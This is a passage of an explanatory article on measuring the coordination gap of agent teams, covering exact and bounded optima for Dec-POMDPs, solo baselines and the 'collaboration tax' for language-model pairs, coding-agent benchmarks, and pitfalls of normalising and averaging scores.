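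The search can avoid scoring most joint policies. At horizon 4, the tiger problem has about 2 × 10¹⁴ of them, and the search scored about 945 million, or roughly one in 218,000. The researchers also tried a problem about sending messages over a shared channel, which has the same numbers of agents, actions and observations as the example in the earlier table. There the search scored 33.6 million joint policies at horizon 4, about 3% of the total. It found the best one within minutes but could need much longer to prove that it was the best.

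*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) computes the optimum exactly by turning the problem into an integer program. On the tiger problem, this was generally slower than search or dynamic programming at horizon 3, but the best version was clearly faster at horizon 4. Garrido-Merchán describes an exact way to rewrite a Dec-POMDP as a problem for a single planner, which tracks probabilities over everything the agents might have seen. This requires the transition and observation probabilities, so someone who has only a simulator that runs episodes without giving those probabilities can't apply the method directly.

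The next table compares the exact decentralised optimum from Szer and colleagues with the two optima that are easier to compute. The central planner receives what both agents hear, and the full-state planner is given the tiger's location.

| Horizon | Decentralised optimum | Central optimum | Full-state optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | 10.8 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 13.0 | 60 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 22.7 | 80 |

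At horizon 2, separate agents can do no better than listen twice and lose 4. A central planner has both agents listen once and compares the two sounds. If the sounds agree, which happens 74.5% of the time, both agents open the door away from where they heard the tiger. Otherwise they listen again. The planner earns 10.8 on average, so even the best team of separate agents falls 14.8 short of the central optimum and 44 short of the full-state one. Oliehoek and colleagues consider these easier bounds too loose to be useful for judging planning methods.

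The decentralised optimum also falls slightly when the horizon goes from 3 to 4, because the agents have to act at every step and even listening reduces their reward by 2. A researcher who changes the episode length therefore has to recompute the optimum rather than assume it rises in proportion.

### Reporting the gap as a range

When exact methods fail, a researcher can still find one number that the optimum cannot exceed and another that it must at least equal. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, set out the task in this way. Write J for the achieved reward and J* for the unknown optimum. The procedure has three steps:

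1. Solve a relaxed version of the problem exactly, for example by letting the agents see the state or pool their observations. Its optimal reward is an upper bound, U.
2. Find the best joint policy available that obeys the original rules. Its average reward is a lower bound, L.
3. Since L ≤ J* ≤ U, report that the coordination gap lies between L − J and U − J.

Suppose a team achieves 60, the best known joint policy earns 80, and the relaxed problem has an optimum of 100. The gap is then between 20 and 40, and the team achieves between 60% (60/100) and 75% (60/80) of the optimum. If a later team earns 85 under the same rules, its policy becomes the best known one and the lower bound L rises to 85. The later team's gap is between 0 and 15, and the first team's is now between 25 and 40.

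The upper bound has to come from a proof or an exact solution. A single agent trained with access to the full state may play badly, so its score is only a lower bound on the full-state optimum and can't be used as a ceiling. Nor is the score a lower bound on the decentralised optimum, because the agent used information that the team lacks.

Some comparisons don't require knowing the optimum. If one team earns 60 and another earns 70 on the same task, the second team's gap is smaller by 10, whatever the optimum is. Uncertainty about the optimum matters when we want to know what fraction of the first team's gap the second team has closed. That fraction is a half if the optimum is 80, but a quarter if it is 100.

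A better joint policy narrows the range by raising the lower bound, and a tighter relaxation narrows it by reducing the upper bound. Koops and colleagues did both for problems with up to 100 steps. For the lower bound, they searched for policies in which each agent remembers only its last few observations, which leaves far fewer policies to consider. For the upper bound, they let the agents learn the state periodically instead of at every step. Between these moments, each agent has only its own observations to go on. Longer intervals usually give a tighter bound but require more computation.

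The table below gives results over 50 steps for four standard problems, including the best values taken from earlier work. The third column gives the best upper bound, and the last gives the full-state optimum, which is much easier to compute.

| Problem | Best policy listed | Best upper bound | Full-state optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents and a tiger | 81.0 | 101.3 | 1,000 |
| Two robots meeting on a grid | 40.49 | 47.21 | 48.81 |
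| Two Mars rovers | 128.9 | 132.8 | 145.0 |
| Two robots pushing boxes | 1,209.8 | 1,218.4 | 1,306.2 |

For box pushing, the bounds are so close that the optimum's exact value hardly matters. A team that earned 1,000 would have a gap between 209.8 and 218.4. For the tiger problem, the improved upper bound is about a tenth of the full-state one, but the bounds are still 20 apart. This is partly because the lower bound is too low. Koops and colleagues note that agents with a longer memory can earn more than 81.0.

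The full-state bound is also much looser for the tiger problem than for the other problems in the table, where the full-state optimum exceeds the best policy by roughly 8% to 21%. A planner who sees the tiger earns 20 at every step, whereas agents that can't see it spend most of their time gathering evidence. Before relying on a full-state bound, a researcher should consider how much of the task consists of gathering information.

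### ALEM, where the maximum may be out of reach

Large benchmarks for language models rarely come with an exact optimum or the optimum of a relaxed version of the problem. Many report scores as a percentage of the maximum points, which is a valid upper bound but may be far above what any team could achieve.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* introduced ALEM in June 2026. Three agents explore a computer-generated world with nine levels, where they gather resources, make tools, build and fight for up to 10,000 steps. The team earns points the first time any agent completes each achievement on a list. The achievements are worth 376 points in total, including 159 for coordination tasks such as mining a block together. This total is an upper bound on the optimal score, but nobody has shown that a team can complete the whole list in one episode.

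The researchers compared teams of language models with several other players. On the hard setting, they scored as follows:

| Team | Share of the 376 points |
|---|---|
| Language models, average of 13 | 6.2% |
| Scripted policy with access to the full state | 11.4% |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 15.3% |
| Best language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 15.4% |
| Three human players | 22.1% |

The humans were three of the paper's authors, and they stopped after 455 of the 10,000 steps, with all three players still alive. Later steps could not have reduced their score, because achievements count once and the team keeps the points. The optimum in that world is therefore at least 22.1% of the maximum, and probably much higher.

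Using 22.1% and 100% as the lower and upper bounds on the optimum gives a very wide range. The average language-model team falls between about 60 and 353 points short of the optimum and achieves between 6% and 28% of it. The best model achieves between 15% and 70%, so the published scores don't show whether its team is weak or fairly good.

The human players' score gives only a rough lower bound because it comes from one session in one generated world, while the models' scores are averages over 10 or 20 runs. The players also shared a keyboard and could talk freely, so they may have had more information in common than the models did. It therefore seems safest to treat their score as a lower bound on the central optimum.

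The scripted policy was meant to show how much of the maximum is attainable. It saw the whole map, controlled all three players, and could simulate the next step before acting. On the easy setting it scored 31.1%, more than the humans or any model. On the hard setting it scored less than the best language model, so its score there cannot be an upper bound, and the researchers don't present it as one.

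The lower bound on the optimum could increase if the human team played a full episode or the trained agents trained for longer, since the agents' score had reached 18% after three billion steps and was still rising. Lowering the upper bound would require showing that certain achievements are impossible in a given world, or that no team has time to complete them all.

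## Using a single agent as the standard

Most tasks for language-model agents have no computable optimum, and a range as wide as the one for ALEM gives little idea of whether a team is any good. Researchers therefore usually compare a team with a solo baseline, the score of one agent given the whole task and all the information. The agent normally runs on the same model as the team. If it succeeds where the team fails, the model evidently has the skills the task needs, and the loss probably comes from having to work as a team. (Where each agent serves a different user, the comparable baseline is a coordinator that serves them all.)

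### What makes the comparison fair

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) compared how well models solved mazes alone and in pairs. They generated mazes on a 6 × 6 grid and made two copies of each, hiding about half the squares in each copy but leaving every square visible in at least one. A single agent got the complete maze. Then two copies of the same model got one partial map each and had up to 50 turns to find a route, agreeing on every move. Half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze alone, but almost all of them did worse in pairs.

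In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 wrote the coordinates of squares in different orders, one with the row first and the other with the column first. The mismatch was easy to miss because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same either way.

The comparison depends on four conditions:

- One agent can do the task easily. When a single agent and a pair both score near zero, the difference between them is also near zero, and this would look like perfect coordination.
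- Each agent's half is necessary. An agent that saw the whole maze could ignore its partner and do as well as it would alone.
- Scoring is mechanical. In the maze test, a language model extracts the agreed route from the conversation, but a program checks that route against the maze. The program tries many numbering schemes and keeps the most favourable result.
- Effort is matched. Conversation gives a pair several chances to catch a mistake, so the researchers let the single agent review its answer before submitting it.

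They also gave one agent both partial maps. About a third of the models did worse with these than with the complete maze, and this part of the loss can't be due to having a partner.

### The collaboration tax

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues extended the maze design to 32 tasks and measured the loss as a "collaboration tax":

tax = solo score − pair score

Of the 32 tasks, 11 are spatial, such as mazes and street maps with one-way roads. Another 11 concern relations, such as questions about a family tree, and 10 are constraint puzzles, such as seating plans and meeting schedules. Each score is an average over 50 runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 11 models, this made 17,600 paired conversations. Dividing the tax by the solo score gives the share of its solo performance that a model loses by working with a copy of itself.

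| Task family | One agent, full information | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint puzzles | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

The last column averages the shares lost in individual cases, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from pooled scores. All 11 models lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint puzzles. The loss also fell steadily as capability rose. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 lost 6%, scoring 0.994 alone and 0.932 in a pair. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and most of the other models are no newer, so current models may well lose less.

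Giving one agent both partial views lowers reward by at most 0.05. Splitting the same two views between two agents lowers it by a further 0.10 to 0.27, which is between 80% and 86% of the total loss. The models can evidently combine two partial descriptions, but they do it much less well through conversation.

To find out where the conversations went wrong, the researchers collected 700 descriptions of failures and sorted them by stage:

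1. **Grounding.** The agents state only facts that one of them actually has.
2. **Querying.** At least one agent asks its partner for a specific missing fact.
3. **Integration.** An agent writes out the combined picture before it proposes an answer.
4. **Re-derivation.** The partner works through the answer again before accepting it.

A pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents failed at grounding on a street map. One agent swapped the row and column of each wall on its map, so it reported the wall at (3,1) as being at (1,3). Its partner never questioned the list, and they planned a route around walls that weren't there.

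About two-thirds of the failed conversations broke down at two or more stages, and 13% showed no fault at any stage. A fault that is common in failed conversations need not have caused the failures, so the researchers also tried to prevent each fault. They added instructions to the prompt for agents to name the source of every fact, ask a specific question, write out the combined picture, and redo the partner's calculation before finishing. These instructions recovered 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Conversations took fewer turns, so the agents did not improve just by talking longer. Different instructions seemed to matter for different tasks. On spatial tasks, the full set recovered 27% of the tax, but the set without the instruction to redo the calculation recovered only 2%. The margins of error for single instructions are wide, however.

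Matching effort can change the tax considerably. When Sonnet 4.5 worked alone, reviewing its own answer raised its score from 0.899 to 0.945, while a pair of Sonnets scored 0.869. The tax was therefore 0.076 with the review and would have been 0.030 without it. Sun and colleagues write that removing the review would, if anything, widen the tax, but a lower solo score makes the tax smaller. For GPT-5, the review made almost no difference.

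### What the two propositions require

Sun and colleagues support their measure with two propositions. One, mentioned earlier, is that a pair can't beat the best policy for an agent with all the information. The tax therefore can't be negative if the pair's answer depends only on the two partial views and the single agent plays optimally. The first condition holds because of how they split the tasks. The second depends on the model, and the single agent's score gives a rough check on it, since no score can exceed 1.

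When the single agent falls short of the central optimum, the tax is only part of the coordination gap:

coordination gap = (central optimum − solo score) + tax

If a perfect score is possible on every task, GPT-5's gap is 0.068. It loses 0.006 of that even when working alone, and working in a pair adds the other 0.062. GPT-4o mini scores 0.575 alone, which is 0.425 short of a perfect score. The tax is a close estimate of the whole gap for GPT-5, but for GPT-4o mini it leaves out a large loss unrelated to teamwork.

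On constraint puzzles, pairs of Sonnet 4.5 agents and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents outscored a single agent running the same model, so the single agent's score was below the optimum.

The other proposition is that the tax is positive exactly when a pair scores less than its better member would score alone with all the information. In cooperative game theory, such a pair violates "max-superadditivity". The proposition only restates the definition of the tax, so no experiment could contradict it.

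The researchers' test with mixed pairs used a different standard from the one in the definition. They paired GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano and compared the pair's score with 0.932, the score of two GPT-5 agents together. The mixed pair scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model spoke first. This was 0.18 to 0.23 below the score of two GPT-5 agents, and 0.24 to 0.29 below that of GPT-5 working alone. Two copies of nano scored 0.352, so the midpoint between the two kinds of matched pair is 0.64, and the strong partner helped more than a simple average would suggest.

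### Two coding agents on one program

Software development is a more realistic test, although it meets fewer of the conditions. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 coding tasks, each of which involves adding two new features to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but they tend to require changes to the same code, and in 77% of tasks even the reference solutions conflict. Each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the program, and the two can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all the tests. In the solo baseline, one agent builds both features.

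Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, both models from the second half of 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, which significantly reduced conflicting edits for most models but didn't significantly change how often the agents succeeded. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents avoided conflicting edits but still failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

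The gap in success between one agent and two was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. This is partly because the researchers defined difficulty by how often single agents failed. On the hardest tasks, single agents rarely succeeded, so pairs could not do much worse. On the easiest tasks, the researchers suggest, agents had effort to spare for coordination.

Since a single agent fails about half the time, coding difficulty might explain some of the pairs' failures. In a version of the paper for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues look separately at tasks where each agent can build its own feature when working alone. Pairs of the best models still failed about half the time. The paper also reports that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. A much higher score is evidently possible under these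 constraints, so splitting the work can't be the only cause of the agents' loss.

Newer results are better, and some teams now beat the single agent. In May 2026, the benchmark's own project, CooperBench (2026), tested GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents with a shared code repository | 329 of 645 | 51% |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% |
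| A lead agent and a member, with a shared task list and notes | 390 of 636 | 61% |

The equal agents did far better than the pairs in January, but they used a different model and different software, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the model. The lead helped by combining the two agents' work. Without a lead, when the two sets of changes conflicted, the scoring software kept only the first agent's work, which lacked the second feature. In another 32% of cases, the equal agents produced identical code, often because both had adopted the solution to one feature and lost the other. The lead resolved many of the conflicts, though the median task took about half a minute longer than with a single agent.

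The size of the team's advantage over a single agent is uncertain. On a subset of 50 tasks, CooperBench (2026) reported a lead of only two points, which is within the noise.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. One agent solved 26, and two agents working as ordinary peers solved 13. Two agents solved 28 when software enforced shared rules, such as who must review a change. The two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but the difference between 13 and 28 probably isn't.

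Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If nobody can pass those tasks, the highest possible score on the full set is 72%. Excluding them would raise the pair and solo scores by the same factor, so the ratio between the scores would not change.

### Facts spread across a group

A hidden-profile test gives each member of a group some facts that everyone knows and some that only that member knows. The shared facts favour the wrong choice. The group can find the right one only if members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

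Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes such a test with groups of four agents. The agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. In groups of Claude Mythos 5, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

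The weaker groups were right less than half the time, so they would have done better by tossing one coin. They failed to use the information, and the shared facts also led them to the wrong answer. The discussion didn't correct this.

The solo baseline suits this test well because the single agent is close to perfect, which makes its score a good estimate of the central optimum. If the discussion is long enough for every member to state every fact, the group could do just as well, so the decentralised optimum is almost the same. In that case, the gap of about 15 points for Mythos 5, and of 64 points or more for the others, is almost entirely due to poor play. Since the set-up was the same for every model, the smaller gap for Mythos 5 also shows that working in a group doesn't cause a fixed loss.

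### Comparing a team with its best member

A team of different models has several possible solo baselines. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) compared each team with its best member and with a more demanding standard, "at least one correct", which is the score the team would get if it followed a member with the right answer whenever there was one.

They formed teams of four different models and gave every member the same questions, 100 from each of five benchmarks. The members answered separately, discussed the question for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the researchers told the team which member was the most expert on the question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

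| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best member alone | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the "at least one correct" standard. Teams fell 14% short of their best member on MATH-500 but less than 4% short on the other four benchmarks, and these smaller losses could be noise because each benchmark had 100 questions. When the team knew who the expert was, it beat its best member on four of the five benchmarks. The paper's claim that teams consistently fail to match their expert is therefore true only if the expert can be a different member for each question.

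"At least one correct" is also a doubtful upper bound, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. If four members guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 68% of the time, but such a team could not reach that score by discussion. But a team might also solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, and it would then exceed the bound.

The evidence that teams waste expertise is stronger in the paper's other experiments, which used the older and smaller models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, a team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and only one member had the coast guard's reasoning. The team's error was 56% larger than the expert's. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, and its error was still 59% larger. In a similar task about surviving on the Moon, teams whose members proposed compromises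 more often did worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams lost more. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable is part of the cause, but they did not test this.

### When a team beats the single agent

A solo baseline usually has only one agent's capacity to act, so even if that agent makes no mistakes, its reward can be far below the central optimum, which uses all the agents at once.

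Suppose a job consists of four independent reports, each of which takes an hour, and the deadline is in two hours. One agent finishes two reports. Four agents could finish all four, but two of them choose the same one, so the team finishes three. The team lost one report to poor coordination, so its coordination gap is 1. But the solo score minus the team score is −1, which might suggest that the team coordinated perfectly.

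Teams can also divide up material that would not fit into one model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Both advantages matter when searching large programs for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21.

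The coordinating agents' lead is smaller after adjusting for the tokens used and the code searched. The coordinating agents used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the separate agents used 6.5 million. The coordinating agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of their finds were outside the core directories, where Anthropic had confined the separate agents' search. That leaves about 32 flaws in the core directories, compared with the separate agents' 21. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in tokens per flaw within the core code.

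Both methods used many agents, so neither total is a solo baseline. Together they found 275 flaws, with only 12 in common, and the coordinating agents missed nine of the 275, so neither total is the optimum.

Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT made a broader comparison that did include a single agent in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models on six benchmarks, comparing one agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents that debate as equals, agents under a central organiser, and a mixture of the last two. Each team had the same total step limit as the single agent. The table shows how the average scores of the worst and best kinds of team differed from the single agent's.

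| Benchmark | Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

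In financial analysis, agents can study different sources at the same time, and the average score rose from 0.349 with one agent to 0.631 with a team under a central organiser. In PlanCraft, each step changes what is available for the next, so there is little work to divide among agents. Teams still created separate jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used steps on messages.

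Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their averages fit this only loosely. On Workbench, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, yet one kind of team did slightly better. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single agent succeeded only 32% of the time, yet teams whose agents never communicated did much worse. The results for bug fixing and command-line tasks rest on just 20 tasks for each combination of model and team. The models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

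Equal limits on steps don't guarantee equal effort, either. According to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, which covers an earlier version of the study, teams that combined an organiser with debate took about six times as many reasoning turns as single agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks and found that extra agents improved accuracy only with a sufficiently capable model. Cost grew roughly in line with the number of agents, and accuracy was highest at an intermediate level of complexity. A single agent with the same budget might have tried each task several times, so a fair solo baseline should allow for repeated attempts.

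A solo baseline is therefore only a lower bound on the central optimum, and if a team with the same model and information scores higher, that score should be used instead. In the May results from CooperBench, two equal agents running GPT-5.5 scored about 5 points below a single agent but 10 points below the team with a lead. Their gap to the central optimum is probably at least 10 points, about twice the gap measured against the solo baseline.

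## Turning scores into a gap that can be compared

A coordination gap of 6 is large when the optimal reward is 10 and negligible when it is 10,000. To compare teams across tasks, researchers usually convert the gap to a proportion, and the result depends heavily on how they convert it.

### Three forms of the gap

The gap has three common forms, where J0 is the score of a baseline, a simple policy that sets the zero point of the scale:

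- the difference between the optimum and the achieved reward, J* − J;
- the ratio, or share of the optimum, J / J*;
- the normalised score, (J − J0) / (J* − J0), which is the share of the distance from the baseline to the optimum that the team has covered.

In the A/B game, the agents who flip coins earn 4 out of a possible 10. The baseline is a pair that always mismatches and earns 0. The table shows the effect of adding 100 to every reward or multiplying every reward by ten.

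| | Original | 100 added | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved and optimal reward | 4 and 10 | 104 and 110 | 40 and 100 |
| Difference | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Ratio | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| Normalised score | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Neither change affects what the agents should do or how often they mismatch, yet the first makes a poor pair's ratio look nearly perfect. The ratio makes sense only when zero reward has a natural meaning, such as no items collected. For this reason, *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) restricts its relative gap to objectives that are always positive. Neither change alters the normalised score. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (Fasano, Piermarini and Roma, 2026) uses the same idea to compare optimisation programs, with their common starting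 point as the baseline.

### Negative rewards and narrow scales

The ratio of achieved to optimal reward can be misleading or undefined when rewards can be negative. In the two-step tiger problem, the decentralised optimum is −4, so a team that earns −8 has a ratio of 2 and appears twice as good as a perfect one. In the rescuers' problem with the larger penalty, the decentralised optimum is 0 and the ratio is undefined. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) avoids this by normalising scores between that of a team that acts at random and a fixed reference score. On one of its tasks, the random team scores −512 and the reference score is 0, so a ratio to the reference would be undefined.

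A normalised score can still mislead if the baseline is very poor. In the tiger problem, agents that act at random earn about −46 per step, or −139 over three steps. Agents that only listen earn −6 over the same three steps, and the optimum is 5.19. With random play as the baseline, the agents that only listen have a normalised score of 92%.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of games for testing how trained agents handle unfamiliar social situations, had the same problem. It normalises scores between those of a random agent and an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario. In a game called Coins, the random agent's score was a large negative number, so all the trained agents looked good by comparison although none had learned to cooperate. In several other scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so its score was useless as an upper reference point.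 A later contest used the suite's published baselines, and *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a score above 1 there means the agents beat the best baseline, which they could do without coming close to the optimum.

Another problem is that small differences in reward become large differences in score when the optimum is close to the baseline. If the baseline earns 9.8 and the optimum is 10, a team that earns 9.9 scores 50% and one that earns 9.7 scores −50%. If the baseline and optimum are equal, the score is undefined. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw et al.) leaves out team games in which every outcome gives the same total reward. This is reasonable because those games have no gap to measure, but researchers should report how many tasks they drop.

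Normalising can reverse the ranking of policies if the reference policy used in place of the optimum does worse than the baseline. Suppose random play earns 0, the reference earns −10 and the team earns −5. The team's normalised score is 0.5, below the reference's 1, although the team earned more. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) inverts the fraction in such cases, which gives 2. This ranks the team above the reference, but it also gives a high score to a team that did worse than random play, so raw scores would be clearer.

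### Robots choosing goals

When lower numbers are better, the same formula works with the signs reversed. If C is the team's cost, C0 the baseline's and C* the lowest possible, the normalised score is (C0 − C) / (C0 − C*).

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, November 2026) tested language models on a task in which two to six robots must each reach a different goal on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles. Each robot has its own copy of the same model, sees the whole map and ranks the goals. The robots then exchange rankings once. When several want the same goal, each names the robot that should get it, without further discussion. If they disagree, they try once more, and if they still disagree, a random draw decides. The score is the number of steps until the last robot arrives, so lower is better. The researchers ran five trials per model on each of 100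 maps.

The baseline is a greedy rule that sends each robot to its nearest goal and breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered robot. The table gives some of the results.

| | Mean steps | Difference | Ratio (optimum ÷ steps) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.36 | 4.19 | 76% | −43% |
| Greedy rule | 16.11 | 2.94 | 82% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 15.37 | 2.20 | 86% | 25% |
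| Gemma 4 12B | 13.78 | 0.61 | 96% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.74 | 0.57 | 96% | 81% |
| Optimum | 13.17 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The best model closes 81% of the gap between the greedy rule and the optimum, while the greedy rule scores 82% on the plain ratio. A summary that reported "about 80% of optimal" could describe either result. Llama 3.1 8B takes longer than the greedy rule but still scores 76% on the ratio, which looks respectable.

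The researchers found the optimum by checking every assignment of robots to goals (at most 720). They used the length of each robot's shortest route and ignored any time robots spend getting out of each other's way. The true optimum may therefore be slightly higher than 13.17, and the remaining gap slightly smaller.

The means leave out failed trials, in which the robots had not all arrived after 100 steps. This favours the greedy rule, which failed in 10 of its 500 trials, while the two Gemma models failed in none. Counting each failure as 100 steps would raise the greedy mean to about 17.8 and the best model's normalised score to 88%. Counting each as 200 steps would raise the score to 91%, and the task provides no basis for choosing between these penalties. Rascoussier and colleagues use a gap with a worst possible value, assign that value to every run that finds no valid solution, and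 also report the number of such runs. This prevents a method from improving its average by failing on the hardest tasks.

Normalising also allows a rough comparison with an earlier experiment on different maps, where GPT-4.1 needed 15.50 steps, the greedy rule 17.93 and the optimum 13.93. GPT-4.1 closed 61% of the gap between the greedy rule and the optimum. Sinishaw and colleagues offer this as context, not as a direct comparison. Normalising corrects for longer routes, but the last part of the gap may be harder to close on some maps.

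### Choosing the baseline

Comparison with a random baseline shows whether the agents have any skill at the task, and comparison with a greedy one shows whether they improve on a simple rule. Neither comparison reveals much about coordination, because a team can beat both baselines by having more capable members. A baseline that isolates coordination should keep the same agents and remove only their coordination mechanism.

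The goal-assignment study has such a baseline, which reuses the robots' initial rankings from every trial but gives each contested goal to the lowest-numbered robot. With this rule, teams took 14.37 steps using Gemma 4 E4B's rankings and 18.13 using Qwen's. When the models settled the conflicts themselves, the step counts fell to 13.74 and 15.37, closing 53% of the distance from the baseline to the optimum for Gemma and 56% for Qwen. By this measure, the two models settle conflicts about equally well, although their normalised scores against the greedy rule are 81% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen. Most of Qwen's shortfall arises earlier, because it ranks goals badly, and it produces more than twice as many conflicts as Gemma.

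A baseline without communication also needs enough computing effort. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviews comparisons from nine studies of language-model teams. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote over five separate answers reached 74.7%. The debaters produce those same five answers in their opening round, so the discussion made the result worse. If a perfect score is possible, the debate's normalised score is 14% with the single answer as the baseline and −13% with the vote as the baseline.

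Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a result for repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the team did no better than repeated sampling. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that doesn't require the team and the baseline to use exactly the same resources. The rule credits a team with a gain from coordination only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources, and it rules out a gain if a baseline does equally well with no more resources than the team used.

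### Averaging over tasks

Suppose a team attempts three tasks with very different rewards:

| Task | Baseline | Team | Optimum | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 3 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 10 | −100% |

The average of the three normalised scores is 13%. Adding the rewards before normalising gives 90%, because the second task outweighs the others. The low average comes almost entirely from the third task, where the team was only 0.2 below the baseline.

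Averaging the normalised scores gives every task equal weight, which suits benchmarks with arbitrary reward scales. Summing rewards across tasks before normalising is better when they share a unit that matters, such as money or trees saved. When averaging normalised scores, it seems sensible to set a minimum distance between baseline and optimum before seeing the results, and to list the raw scores of tasks below that minimum. Neither method shows rare disasters or an unequal split of the reward among agents.

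Another problem arises when each team has its own baseline. Suppose one model scores 0.90 alone and 0.72 in a pair, and another scores 0.50 alone and 0.45 in a pair. The second keeps 90% of its solo score and the first only 80%, yet the first is better both alone and in a pair. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) describes the same effect in computer processors, where a faster design can get a lower relative score because its single-core result is so good. Dividing by a model's own solo score is useful for measuring what it loses by working in a pair, but not for choosing between pairs. The paper also notes that if all systems share one baseline, the geometric mean of their ratios gives the same ranking whichever baseline is used. However, normalised scores can be zero or negative, and the geometric mean doesn't work for those.

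Average scores can also mislead when one point of score represents a different amount of cost above zero than below it. Sinishaw and colleagues score each conflict between robots from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with the worst Nash equilibrium at 0. In one example, the worst outcome costs 11, the best costs 5 and the equilibrium costs 8.75. Robots that reach the best outcome half the time and the worst the other half have an average score of 0, the same as the equilibrium. But their average cost is 8, which is better than the equilibrium and would score 0.2.

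### How large a difference has to be

The chance differences of up to 18 points in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (June 2026) come from an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 100 simulated customer-service requests under three set-ups. The first had no coordination. The second gave the agent a summary of earlier failures at the start. The third added a warning to the response the agent received whenever the agent repeated an action from an earlier failed attempt. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to report, so the set-ups should have performed equally well. The researchers compared them task by task, then repeated the whole experiment. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

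| Comparison on the first attempt | First run | Second run | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination minus warnings | +10 | 0 | +5 |
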